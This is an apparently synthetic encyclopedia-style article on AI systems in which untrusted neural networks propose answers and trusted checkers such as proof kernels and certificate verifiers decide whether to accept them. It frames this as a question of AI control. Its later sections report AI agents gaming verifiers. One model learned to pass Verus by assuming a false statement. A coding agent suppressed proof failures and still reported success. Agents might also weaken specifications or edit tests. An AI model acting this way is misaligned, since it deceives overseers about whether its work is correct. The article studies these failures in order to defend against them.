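# AI systems in which untrusted neural networks propose and trusted procedures decide

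## Separating the search for an answer from the decision to accept it

A computer system can use one part to search for an answer, by any method that works, and another, usually far simpler, to decide whether to accept it. Programmers have built systems this way since the 1970s, at first mostly to check mathematical proofs and software. The idea matters more now because the searching part can be a neural network, which is often very good at finding answers but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right.

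A neural network asked to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers might suggest 83 × 97. The user can confirm this by multiplying, since 83 × 100 is 8,300 and subtracting 83 × 3, or 249, leaves 8,051. This check is equally valid whether the network factors 99 numbers in a hundred correctly or only one. If the network had suggested 81 × 99, the product would have been 8,019, and the user would have rejected the pair and asked for another.

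Separating the search from the check is useful because searching takes more work. Somebody who tried the prime numbers in order would need 23 divisions to reach 83, while the check takes one multiplication, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers get longer. But a network asked to factor 8,053, which is prime, would produce one wrong pair after another. Multiplication would reject them all, and the user could not tell from the rejections alone whether the number is prime or the network is bad at finding factors.

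### Why a network's output carries no guarantee

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers that encode an image or a piece of text, multiplies, adds and transforms them in successive layers, and produces numbers that other software interprets as a label, a word or a steering angle. The formula can have many billions of multipliers, called parameters. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets their values, usually by starting them at random and adjusting them a little at a time so that the formula scores better on a large set of examples.

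Engineers who certify conventional software trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that requirements can't be traced to learned parameters in this way. It proposes treating the network as a black box and judging it by its performance, with separate verification of the dataset, the trained model and the model's operation on new inputs.

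Performance figures are evidence of how well a network does on average. A network that gets 9,990 of 10,000 test cases right will probably do about as well on further cases from the same source. The figure doesn't show whether the network's answer in a particular case is right, and it is less informative when the inputs come from a different source. Random testing can also miss failures that a deliberate search would find. *Position* (2025), a critique of the certificates that researchers issue for networks' robustness, treats it as known that a learned model's output can change when its input is altered without changing the meaning.

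### Terms

The *proposer* is the untrusted component, usually a neural network, that suggests candidates but cannot accept them. The *trusted procedure* is the fixed algorithm that accepts, rejects or reweights those candidates, and the system's guarantee depends on it. A trusted procedure that tests one candidate against a stated condition is a *checker*. One of the simplest checkers multiplies two numbers and compares the result with 8,051.

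The *specification* is the formal statement of the condition, and it needs care even here. If it requires only two whole numbers whose product is 8,051, then 1 × 8,051 meets it, and a network could return that pair every time. To rule this out, the user has to specify that both numbers must be larger than one. A user who wants prime factors has to specify that too, and needs a checker that tests whether the factors are prime.

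Write *S*(*x*) for "candidate *x* meets the specification" and *C*(*x*) for "the checker accepts *x*". The checker is *sound* if

$$\text{for every } x:\quad C(x) \Rightarrow S(x)$$

and *complete* if

$$\text{for every } x:\quad S(x) \Rightarrow C(x).$$

A sound checker never accepts a candidate that violates the condition, but it may reject some that meet it. A complete checker accepts every candidate that meets the condition. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Designers who cannot have both usually keep soundness, because rejecting a good answer wastes time, whereas accepting a bad one breaks the guarantee. Soundness covers every candidate, whatever its source, so it holds however often the network proposes wrong answers.

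Many answers are hard to check on their own, so the proposer may have to supply a *certificate*, extra data *w* that lets the checker confirm the answer without repeating the search. Soundness must then hold for every *x* and every *w*, including a *w* made up to deceive the checker. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning itself. One party runs an expensive training algorithm once and issues a certificate with the result. Any user can verify the certificate later, and the guarantee must hold even for a user who knows nothing about the data distribution.

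The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. In the factoring example, it includes the multiplication code, the parser that extracts "83" and "97" from the network's text, the processor that runs them and the specification, but not the network.

### Answers, samples and actions

Factoring illustrates a guarantee about answers, namely that every accepted answer meets a stated condition. Two other guarantees also separate proposing from deciding, but they ensure different things.

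When the output is a set of samples, the guarantee concerns how often each kind of sample appears. For example, a chemist simulating a liquid wants many arrangements of its molecules, each appearing as often as it should under the laws of physics. Every physically possible arrangement is a valid sample, so checking them one at a time can't reveal whether some kinds appear too often or too rarely. The trusted procedure therefore accepts or rejects candidates with computed probabilities, as the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm does, or gives them unequal weights, so that the accepted or weighted samples follow the *target distribution*. Unlike in the multiplication example, this correction usually requires some knowledge of how likely the proposer was to suggest each candidate.

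A guarantee on actions means that a whole sequence of actions stays within set limits. Rejecting a bad factorisation does no harm, but a car keeps moving towards a bend after its steering command is rejected. Such a system therefore needs a *fallback*, a trusted action or solver that takes over when the procedure accepts no candidate. For a car, this might be braking to a halt in its lane. The trusted procedure permits a proposed action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. If the fallback works at the start and every permitted action keeps it working, it works at every later moment, whatever the network proposes.

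That argument depends on accurately predicting what each action will do. It therefore needs a *world model*, a formal description of how actions lead to effects. If the model assumes dry asphalt, the argument doesn't apply to braking on ice.

### From LCF to learned certificates

The guarantee on answers has the longest history in computing, and much of it begins with LCF, a proof-checking program that Robin Milner developed at Stanford in 1972. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts that the program stored whole proofs, which filled the machine's memory, and that users could not easily extend its fixed set of proof commands. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and rebuilt LCF to keep theorems but discard their proofs, as a lecturer with a small blackboard erases early steps to make room for later ones.

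Milner made "theorem" a data type in a new programming language, ML, so that a theorem could be trusted even after its proof had been discarded. The type's only initial values were axioms, and its only operations were rules of inference. ML's type checker blocked any program that tried to make a theorem another way. Users could therefore write complex search programs without having to trust them. A faulty program might find nothing, or prove something other than its author intended, but it could not produce a theorem that didn't follow from the axioms by the rules. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, quotes the preface to the 1979 book on Edinburgh LCF, which gives this guarantee "whatever complex procedures are defined".

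LCF has since become the name of the design. The University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* defines it as an architecture in which only a small section of code, the trusted kernel, can make logical inferences. Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof assistant, still relies on such a kernel, according to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019).

Even small kernels have had mistakes. HOL, a descendant of LCF that Gordon built for verifying hardware, let users define new constants by rules that, in Gordon's words, seemed "obviously correct". Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently found that the rules were unsound. The flaw involved type variables, which are placeholders for a kind of object. The statement "any two objects of this kind are equal" is true of a kind with a single member but false of the whole numbers. A user could define a constant as equal to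 such a statement without mentioning the kind in the constant, then prove the constant both true and false, and from that contradiction prove anything. Extra conditions on the rules fixed the problem, and Andrew Pitts then gave informal proofs that the repaired rules could not introduce inconsistency.

LCF protected users from errors in their own search programs, while *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how to protect an operating system from code written by strangers. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run a program inside it attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the method more fully. The host uses the program to compute a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy, then checks that the attached proof proves this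 formula. Since the host derives the formula itself, a dishonest supplier cannot substitute an easier one. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still passes, the altered program is still safe.

Necula contrasts this with digital signatures, which establish who wrote the code. A trusted author can still make errors or act maliciously. However, the proof establishes only that the code satisfies the policy, and the policy may require little. One of Necula's examples is a hand-optimised routine that adds up a list of numbers. The policy requires it to read only permitted memory and, if it finishes, to leave an integer in the result register, so a routine that always returned zero would also pass.

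Algorithm designers arrived at the same arrangement because they were concerned about ordinary bugs. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, an easily verified proof that no bug has compromised that output. Mehlhorn traces the idea back to al-Khwarizmi's work on multiplication. He claims that LEDA, a software library he developed with Stefan Näher, was the first large library to adopt it as a design principle, in 1995. The term "certifying algorithm" followed in 2003. In slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn says that the data accompanying an output should be trivial to check for validity, and that there should be an elementary proof that valid data imply a correct output. The checker should have a simple structure and run in time proportional to the size of its input.

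*Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026), published in the January 2026 *Communications of the ACM*, restates this idea for machine learning. It uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that produce, along with their results, verifiable certificates that the results can be trusted. Like Mehlhorn's extra data, the certificate is meant to give the user grounds for relying on a particular result, but here the result comes from a learned system. In an earlier talk on robots and autopilots, Henzinger described a loop in which neural networks learn a controller together with a certificate of its correctness, and a verifier tests the pair. The networks are used partly to simplify the verifier's task.

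Giacobbe (2025) observes in *Neural certificates* that, when verifying a system, checking a certificate of correctness is much simpler than finding one. The case for separating search from acceptance rests on this difference. But checking can still be much harder than the trivial check Mehlhorn describes. When the certificate is itself a neural network, it proves safety only once it has been verified. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) report in *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically* that the traditional way of verifying it scales badly, because it has to cover the system's possible states exhaustively.

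In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model, which is a network that generates text, proposes certificates for properties of mathematical systems. The surrounding program accepts a certificate only if, for every required condition, either an automatic logic solver reports that no counterexample exists or the kernel of the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof. Separate Lean proofs establish that the conditions imply the property. The statements under test stay fixed during the search, so the model cannot succeed by weakening them. The solver's results are part of the trusted base, so a wrong "no counterexample" would let a bad certificate through.

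### The question for AI control

Suppose a network is highly capable and nobody knows what goals, if any, its training gave it. How much useful work can people get from it while trusting only the procedure that judges its output?

Proof-carrying code is the nearest precedent, since Necula allowed for malicious suppliers. Soundness protects against malicious and careless suppliers alike because it applies to every candidate. However, a strong proposer makes flaws in the trusted base far more likely to be exploited. An honest mathematician might have used HOL for years without finding the flaw in its definitions. A network that searches hard for anything the kernel will accept could well find such a flaw, even without ill intent, if exploiting it is easier than finding a genuine proof.

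Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a billion lines for the proof assistant Rocq in a single verification project. Nobody is going to read that many lines, so confidence in them has to come from Rocq's kernel and the statements it checked. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but still does not feel much confidence on hearing that a system has been verified, since verified systems can have bugs.

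If the trusted base is correct, a poor or hostile network can waste computing time or fail to produce an acceptable answer, but it cannot make a sound checker accept an output that violates the specification. This follows directly for arithmetic, but for samples, physical actions and tasks whose specification is hard to write, the claim has to be tested against later evidence.

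## Certificates that let a simple checker decide

A pair of factors carries its own evidence, because anyone can multiply them. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, puts yes-or-no questions of this sort ("does 8,051 have a factor between 1 and itself?") in a class called NP. A problem belongs to NP if there are a checker *V* that runs in polynomial time and a polynomial *p* such that, for every input *x*,

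$$x \text{ is a yes-instance} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ gives } V(x,w)=1.$$

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The string *w* is the certificate. The formula's right-to-left implication expresses soundness, and its left-to-right implication guarantees that every yes-instance has a certificate short enough to read.

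The best-known NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula lists clauses such as *x* ∨ ¬*y* ("*x* is true or *y* is false"), and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass over the formula.

Nobody has proved that finding a satisfying assignment has to be harder than checking one. If P = NP, which is still an open question, some polynomial-time algorithm can do both. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It holds that solving SAT with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(δ*n*) steps for some fixed δ > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an internal AI system had disproved the hypothesis, and published a Lean formalisation. Popular AI (2026)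 points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that a disproof would not make P equal to NP or give a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

### When the answer is "no"

A failed search, such as the one for factors of the prime 8,053, does not prove that there is nothing to find. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes the same problem in security analysis, where the most valuable answers are negative, such as that no attack path or no cheaper configuration exists. A solver that answers "satisfiable" can return an assignment, but one that answers "unsatisfiable" leaves the user nothing to inspect. Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including the widely used z3.

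A certificate does exist for 8,053. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short one. Here it consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 8,052, which are 2, 3, 11 and 61. The checker raises 2 to the power 8,052, divides by 8,053 and gets remainder 1. It then tries the exponents 8,052/2, 8,052/3, 8,052/11 and 8,052/61, and gets remainders 8,052, 3,497, 2,180 and 6,694. None of these is 1, so no smaller power of 2 leaves remainder 1, and the powers of 2 therefore leave 8,052 different non-zero remainders. These must be all the numbers from 1 to 8,052. Powers of 2 share no factor with 8,053, so neither do their remainders, and no smaller number except 1 divides 8,053. Each power takes about a dozen squarings. Trial division would be just as quick for a number this small, but it is impractical for a 300-digit prime, while the certificate is still manageable.

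Graph colouring gives an even simpler case. A graph is a set of points with edges between some of them, and a two-colouring uses two colours so that the ends of every edge differ. Suppose a program reports that a graph with a million points has no two-colouring. Its certificate can be five points, A to E, with edges A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A. If A is red, B must be blue, C red, D blue and E red, but E shares an edge with A. Starting with blue fails in the same way. The checker only has to confirm that the graph contains these five edges and that five is odd.

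A graph that cannot be two-coloured always contains a cycle of odd length, so the program can always supply one. It colours a starting point red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on outwards, then starts again in any part of the graph it has not reached. If an edge joins two points of the same colour, both points are the same number of steps from the start. Tracing their routes back until they meet gives two paths of equal length *k*, which form a cycle of 2*k* + 1 edges when joined by that edge.

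*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes how Mehlhorn and Näher's library LEDA also returns a certificate when it tests whether a graph can be drawn on a flat page without crossing edges. The certificate is either such a drawing or a Kuratowski subgraph, a pattern that makes one impossible.

### When the answer is "nothing better exists"

A claim of optimality is a negative claim too, though it may not look like one. Take a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums: maximise 3*x* + 5*y*, given that *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6, and neither variable is negative. A solver proposes *x* = 3, *y* = 1. Both limits hold and the value is 14, so 14 is achievable. To show that nothing exceeds it, the solver supplies a multiplier for each limit, 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The checker multiplies and adds:

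$$3x+5y \;=\; 2(x+y)+1(x+3y)\;\le\; 2\cdot 4+1\cdot 6 \;=\; 14.$$

This covers every permitted pair (*x*, *y*) at once. In general, for the problem of maximising *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, the certificate is a vector *u* ≥ 0 with *A*ᵀ*u* ≥ *c*, and then

$$c\cdot x \;\le\; u\cdot Ax \;\le\; u\cdot b .$$

Finding the *u* that makes *u*·*b* smallest is itself a linear program, called the dual. By the strong duality theorem, whenever the original problem has an optimum, the dual has a solution with the same value. Every such problem therefore has a certificate, which needs only one number per limit. Philipp's certificates for z3 use this arithmetic to show that a set of inequalities has no solution, by giving coefficients that make the weighted inequalities add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

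Strong duality can fail when the variables must be whole numbers. The solver can then prove that the minimum objective value is *c* by giving a solution with value *c*, which anyone can check, and a proof that no solution has value *c* − 1 or less. Philipp's AI agents modified clingo, a solver for logic programs, to write optimality proofs of this kind.

### Refuting four clauses

Refutations of this kind often come down to SAT, where a standard certificate format is LRAT. Philipp gives a small example with four numbered clauses:

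1. *x* ∨ *y*
2. *x* ∨ ¬*y*
3. ¬*x* ∨ *y*
4. ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*

Each of the four possible assignments breaks one clause, so a checker could try them all here. An LRAT proof instead adds new clauses that follow from the old ones, each with a hint that lists the clauses to look at, in order.

Step 5 adds the clause *x*, with the hint 1, 2. The checker sets *x* to false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, but clause 2 is false when *x* is false and *y* is true. This is a contradiction, so *x* must be true.

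Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 4 false. An empty clause cannot be true, so if it follows from the four original clauses, no assignment satisfies them.

The certificate includes hints, so the checker never searches. A DRAT checker works with a related format that has no hints, so it has to find the useful clauses itself, which makes it slower and more complicated. A wrong hint can only make a step fail. The certificates can still be enormous, and Philipp's collection includes proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes. On the larger proofs, a checker that AI agents had written and formally verified ran as fast as the fastest unverified checker in the comparison.

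### Why some negative answers may have no short certificate

The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short certificates. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is one such problem, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. If every unsatisfiable formula also had a certificate of polynomial length that a polynomial-time checker could verify, NP and coNP would be equal. Most complexity theorists expect them to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make the two classes equal.

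Firmer results exist for particular ways of writing proofs. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a method in which each step combines two clauses into a new one, needs exponentially many steps to refute a formula stating that *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes with one pigeon per hole. Steps like 5 and 6 above translate into resolution steps with a modest increase in length, so refutations that use only such steps are also exponentially long. LRAT also permits a more powerful kind of step that allows short refutations of the pigeonhole formulas, so the length of a certificate depends on the format as well as the problem.

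*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) notes that McConnell and colleagues wanted every algorithm to be certifying. This may help little with the hardest negative answers, because if the shortest certificate in a given format has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, no network can write it down, however well it searches.

### Letting the checker ask questions

All the certificates so far are fixed texts. In the 1980s theorists began to study checkers that toss coins and question the proposer over several rounds. Researchers call the proposer a prover and the checker a verifier. This approach weakens soundness slightly, because the checker may accept a false claim with some small probability, but it greatly widens the range of claims that a fast checker can confirm.

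The central tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced around 1990. Let *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂. The proposer correctly claims that the values of *g* over all 0/1 inputs, which are 0, 0, 1 and 2, add up to 3. The checker has to confirm this total without adding up all the terms. Both sides calculate modulo a prime, say 101, and the exchange goes as follows.

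The proposer first sends a polynomial in one variable, the sum over *x*₂ alone:

$$s_1(X)=g(X,0)+g(X,1)=X+2X=3X.$$

The checker tests that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 0 + 3 = 3, as claimed. It then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and computes *s*₁(5) = 15. The proposer now has to defend the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 15, and sends

$$s_2(X)=g(5,X)=5+5X.$$

The checker tests that *s*₂(0) + *s*₂(1) = 5 + 10 = 15, draws a second number, say 7, and computes *s*₂(7) = 40. Finally, it evaluates *g* itself once, at (5, 7), and gets 5 + 35 = 40. This matches *s*₂(7), so the checker accepts.

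Suppose the proposer claims a total of 4 instead. The true polynomial 3*X* would fail the first test, so the proposer must send another one, such as 4*X*, which passes because 0 + 4 = 4. But two different straight lines meet at most once, and 4*X* agrees with 3*X* only at 0. When the checker draws 5, the proposer is committed to 20, where the true value is 15. It can send 5 + 10*X* next, which passes the second test because 5 + 15 = 20. When the checker draws 7, this polynomial gives 75, but *g*(5, 7) is 40, so the checker rejects. The checker accepts the false total only if one of the two random draws hits a point where the proposer's line meets the true one, which has a chance of at most 2 in 101. For *n* variables and polynomials of degree at most *d* in each, the bound is *nd*/*p*, where *p* is the prime. A prime near 2⁶¹ brings it below one in a billion billion for this example. The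 proposer must send each polynomial before learning the random number used to test it. Otherwise, it could choose a line that meets the true one at that number.

The protocol also covers unsatisfiable formulas. Each clause becomes a polynomial that is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For example, *x* ∨ *y* becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The product of these polynomials is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so its sum over all 0/1 inputs counts the satisfying assignments. The proposer then uses sum-check to prove that the count is 0, working modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ so that no nonzero count reduces to 0. Every unsatisfiable formula therefore has a short interactive proof, even if some have no short written proof.

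Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. This means that the problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker are exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include every problem in NP and coNP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of bounded length.

Unless the formula has structure it can exploit, the honest proposer has to add up 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms to find the polynomial in the first round of a sum-check over *n* variables. That is 2 terms in the example and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 variables. IP = PSPACE therefore ensures that a sufficiently powerful proposer could convince the checker, but not that anyone can build one. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2008 that the proposer's running time can stay polynomial for ordinary computations that divide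 well into parallel parts.

### From a long proof to kernel steps

Mathematicians want a certificate they can store and check again, so a written proof is the natural choice. Lean, like LCF, relies on a small trusted kernel. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by working out the expression's type and comparing it with the statement.

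An example that de Moura, in *Lean*, uses is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. "*n* is odd" means that there is a *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1. Given such a *k*, a proof has to produce the corresponding number for *n*². The script supplies 2*k*² + 2*k*, since

$$(2k+1)^2 = 2(2k^2+2k)+1,$$

and leaves the algebra to an automatic procedure called grind. The commands in such a script are tactics, and each one transforms the goal until nothing is left to prove. Together they build the finished expression, and users need not trust them, just as with LCF's search programs. The kernel goes through that expression in elementary steps: a function receives an argument of the right type, a definition unfolds into its meaning, two sides of an equation compute to the same value. Someone who offers *k* = 2 as evidence that 3 is odd gets a rejection, since 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

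The kernel's work depends on the length of the proof and the calculations it requires, not on how hard it was to find. For decades the obstacle was writing the proof, since a person had to spell out every step that a textbook skips. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the process was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

### Mathematics that AI found and a kernel accepted

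In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, taking up to three days on some of them. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. During training, the system tried to prove a great many formal statements, and each proof that Lean's kernel accepted reinforced the network that had found it.

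Formal proofs of competition problems are now cheap to produce. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a system that ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on PutnamBench, a collection of 672 problems from a university-level contest. It produced proofs that Lean accepted for every problem, at an average of $4.72 each. About a quarter of that paid for a second AI session that reviewed each proof after Lean had accepted it.

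Research problems cost more, sometimes far more. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force reaches unbounded speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models write. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison priced the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted at $15 million, at the public rate for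 GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that.

Writing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. Most of this is also the proposer's work, since turning an argument into a formal proof requires its own search. The result doesn't depend on any of the 2.7 million messages being right. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, but the kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't depend on the paper either.

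The Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in results released on October 6, concerns a generalisation of two-colouring. Each point of a graph gets one of *k* labels, and each edge has a rule that determines the label at one end from the label at the other. Two-colouring is the case with two labels and the rule "different". If some labelling satisfies every rule, an algorithm can easily find it by labelling one point, following the edges to label the others, and trying a different first label if this fails. The conjecture concerns graphs where a few rules must be broken. It states that for any small ε there is some *k* for which it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish graphs where some labelling satisfies a share 1 − ε of the rules from graphs where none satisfies more than ε. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026)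 describes the problem as extremely hard "even if you’re willing to settle for a poor approximation".

The proof came with a Lean certificate, and at first people had little else to go on. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the new proofs had been understood by a human yet. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, compared the text to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three papers, none of which had Lean code, were later retracted because of a sign error.

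The fullest record of how much work checking takes comes from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the primes. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it took months of expert-guided work with Claude and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee almost seven years to check at 100 pages a day.

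Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by machine took about a day. Sutherland (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) compiled all 175,187 modules without an error and confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a kernel written independently in Rust, accepted the complete exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had also isolated the statement in a separate file that depends only on Lean's standard mathematical library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. One of the checkers, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own correctness. Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) had only just created it, because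 language models had become very good at finding bugs in kernels.

A simple checker can still need a large computer. The Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI reported in August that it had spent less than $2,000 in tokens on each of ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent as much on without result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers OpenAI's December 4 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean has also accepted the central theorem of that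 disproof.

### Software with proofs

The same method works for programs, where the theorem to prove is that the program's output meets the specification for every permitted input. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often off-the-shelf language models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the reasoning and the program's author supplies hints, while in Lean the author must supply a whole proof, though tactics can fill in parts of it.

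VeriContest, released in May 2026, is a benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. Given the specification and a correct program, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, produced an acceptable Verus proof for 13.95% of the problems on its first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for all of the problems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

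One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a whole number. The program keeps two values, the digits still to process and the result so far. For 123 they run through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). A proof has to cover all inputs, so it can't list the steps for each one. It uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds before every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that continuing from the current pair leads to the correct answer. This is true at the start and each pass preserves it, so when no digits remain, the result so far must be the answer. Opus 5.5 found this invariant in about two minutes and wrote some 150 lines of Lean around it. The model could change only the proof. The acceptance test required the theorem statement to match the generated one byte for byte, allowed only the three standard axioms, and repeated the check from scratch on a clean copy.

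The jump from 14% to 100% overstates five months of progress, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt, while Opus 5.5 had up to 40 official checks and saw Lean's error messages after each. Serbanuta and colleagues, who built the verifier they were testing, also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts, so much of the gain comes from letting the proposer try again after a rejection. A sound checker makes these retries safe and also makes weak models useful. In a second run, the cheap model GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, Opus proved the remaining 179, and the recorded cost fell to $643.

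Contest programs are short, but results on code from real projects look similar. Lwin tested agents on 100 proof tasks from 11 software repositories, covering areas such as compilers and type systems. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, solved 93 to 100 of them without any special tools, for $68 to $157 per set of 100. Counting only proofs that use no axioms beyond the three standard ones, the same runs scored 82 to 89, partly because the repositories themselves contain unproved lemmas. GPT-6 Astra, with some strategic guidance from a human operator, completed the largest piece of work, a 28,600-line proof about the calculus of constructions, a logic closely related to Lean's.

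Anyone can recheck a Lean proof, but accepting a Verus result means trusting the answer of the solver z3. Philipp closed most of this gap by having AI agents extend z3 to write certificates and then build verified checkers for them. The main Rust checker is about 46,000 lines long, and no human reviewed its code or its proofs. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers behind 20 Verus projects, taking about as long as Verus itself had. The projects were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work on arbitrary code.

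Success rates drop once the model has to write the specification too. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification from a plain description for 48.31% of problems, and produced a correct specification, program and proof for 5.29%. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) started from plain-language requirements for 164 small C programs and let the models repair failed attempts. With GPT-5.4, 57.9% of the programs passed the prover, but only 44.5% also matched the requirement. With Google's Gemini, 75.6% passed the prover, and 47% (77 of 164) also matched the requirement.

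## What an accepted answer does not establish

When a sound checker accepts an answer, the answer meets the specification, provided the trusted base is correct. The answer can still be bad because the trusted base may contain an error, the specification may not express what its author meant, or many answers may meet the specification and the proposer may propose a harmful one.

### Trusting as little as possible

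Philipp's certificates for z3 and clingo are part of a larger system that tries to trust only what a written list names. AI agents, nearly all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code, definitions and proofs. Philipp assumes that any agent may make mistakes or take the easiest route to a passing verdict. An agent might weaken a specification until it becomes trivial, skip a proof, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker, or report a success that no check supports. The design has to hold against an agent that acts like an adversary rewarded for passing, even if none of the agents is malicious. The solvers and their certificates are untrusted too.

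AI systems have already used assumptions to get past verifiers. The verifier Verus has a command that makes it accept a statement without proof, which is useful as a placeholder while a proof is unfinished. Philipp cites a research project in which a model learned to pass verification by assuming something false, from which any conclusion follows. In another case, a coding agent used an assumption to suppress proof failures and still reported success.

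The system has two checkers for almost every kind of certificate. Agents first wrote the definitions, a soundness proof and a slow reference checker in Isabelle/HOL. Other agents then wrote a fast checker in Rust, and Verus verified it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. The two checkers have separate code and separate proofs, so when both run, a false certificate must pass both to be accepted. Certificates for bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits, such as a processor's integers) and floating-point numbers have only one checker.

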